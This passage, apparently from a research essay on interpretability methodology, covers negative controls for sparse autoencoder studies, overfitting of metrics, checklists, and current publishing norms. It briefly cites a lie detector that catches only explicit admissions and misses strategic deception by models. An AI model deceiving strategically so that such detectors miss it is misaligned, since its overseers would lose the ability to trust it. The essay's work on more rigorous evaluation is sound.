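The study needs 29 SAEs: ten for the trained networks, ten for the randomised copies and nine for the earlier checkpoints. At 12 hours each, they would take 348 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on one A100. Smaller models should take less time. The test with spoiled descriptions needs no further training, and the language model's work would cost about $10 at EleutherAI's estimated prices for a similar score. A researcher who can run only one of these tests should choose the one with spoiled descriptions, because it would have exposed one of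 the two failures.

### What to exempt

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. This seems right, because requiring ten randomised networks before anyone may look at an interesting latent would stop a lot of useful research. But it is hard to know when exploration has ended. Nanda's team aims to get a good signal within about two weeks, and researchers should then try to validate their findings on an objective task. Nanda adds that a successful team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of letting them steer the research.

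The exemption should therefore depend on how researchers use a score, not on what kind of project produced it. A score that helps someone decide where to look next needs no control, but it does need one if it later appears in a paper as evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* takes a similar position in its checklist. It states that the checklist is not meant to discourage exploration, and it rates a modest claim with clear limits above a broader one that the evidence can't support.

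*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts studies of what people understand, since these don't measure fidelity to the network. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this kind of usefulness as

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}),$$

where the predictions are people's guesses about what the model will do. A randomised network would be an odd control here, but the study still needs one. Suppose people predict a model's behaviour correctly 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 70 per cent of the time with one. If an explanation taken from a different model raises their accuracy to 68 per cent, only two of the ten points depend on this model's explanation. The rest may come from paying closer attention, or from facts that are true of most models.

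### Tuning a metric to the test

Researchers can optimise for any fixed set of tests. Nanda warns about this for proxy tasks, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Comparison with randomised networks is especially easy to exploit. Multiplying any interpretability score by the network's accuracy at predicting text would separate trained from randomised networks almost perfectly, even though that accuracy has nothing to do with the explanations. Repeating the comparison with new random weights would not expose the problem, but comparing descriptions of what a single trained network learned with equally accurate descriptions of single words would, because the network's accuracy is the same for both.

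Hidden test cases help with a different problem, fitting a metric to particular examples. Lan and colleagues point to MIB, which keeps some of its test data private. They also recommend checking whether information from a test set could have influenced training, settings or prompts and, if it could, confirming the result on stricter held-out data. For known-groups tests, researchers can also make new cases, for instance by compiling new programs or planting new behaviours. They should also change the kind of contrast from time to time, since a metric may have been fitted to that kind of contrast rather than to the individual cases.

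A checklist can encourage the same behaviour in authors. Lan and colleagues warn that passing one may create a false sense of rigour. This risk applies to their own prototype, which uses a language model to check whether the written account of a circuit contains evidence for a list of requirements, including comparison with null baselines. In a toy example, the prototype detected that the account lacked results from several random seeds. But it checks only the text, so it can't be used to judge whether a reported experiment was good.

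### Current practice

Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can revise at any time, on a shared platform that so far has no users. One of their draft rules is that a circuit explanation fails "a minimum bar" if it still holds after someone randomises the labels or weights. Another is that a method should recover known mechanisms, for example in compiled networks, before anyone applies it to an opaque model. Some researchers think it is too early for standards, or that methods change too fast for them, but Lan and colleagues reply that a field becomes harder to organise as it grows, and that general techniques such as swapping activations are likely to last.

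Current practice falls far short of this. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's main problems. They also report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from another seed, and that few comparisons of SAE types properly account for this. Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. None met all three standards.

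Barez and colleagues propose their own protocol. A researcher defines the behaviour, chooses baselines, applies the method with different seeds and settings, and scores it on accurate attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. The researcher then reports all five scores, including poor ones. The suggested baselines include random directions and individual neurons, and the causal tests use random components of matched size. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that the full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

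These controls would catch many weak methods, but no step in the protocol tests whether a metric can tell a correct explanation from a spoiled one. The rules for publishing don't fill this gap. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist of 16 questions, which Korznikov and colleagues reprint with their answers. The checklist includes questions about error bars and computing resources, but none about whether the authors ran a negative control.
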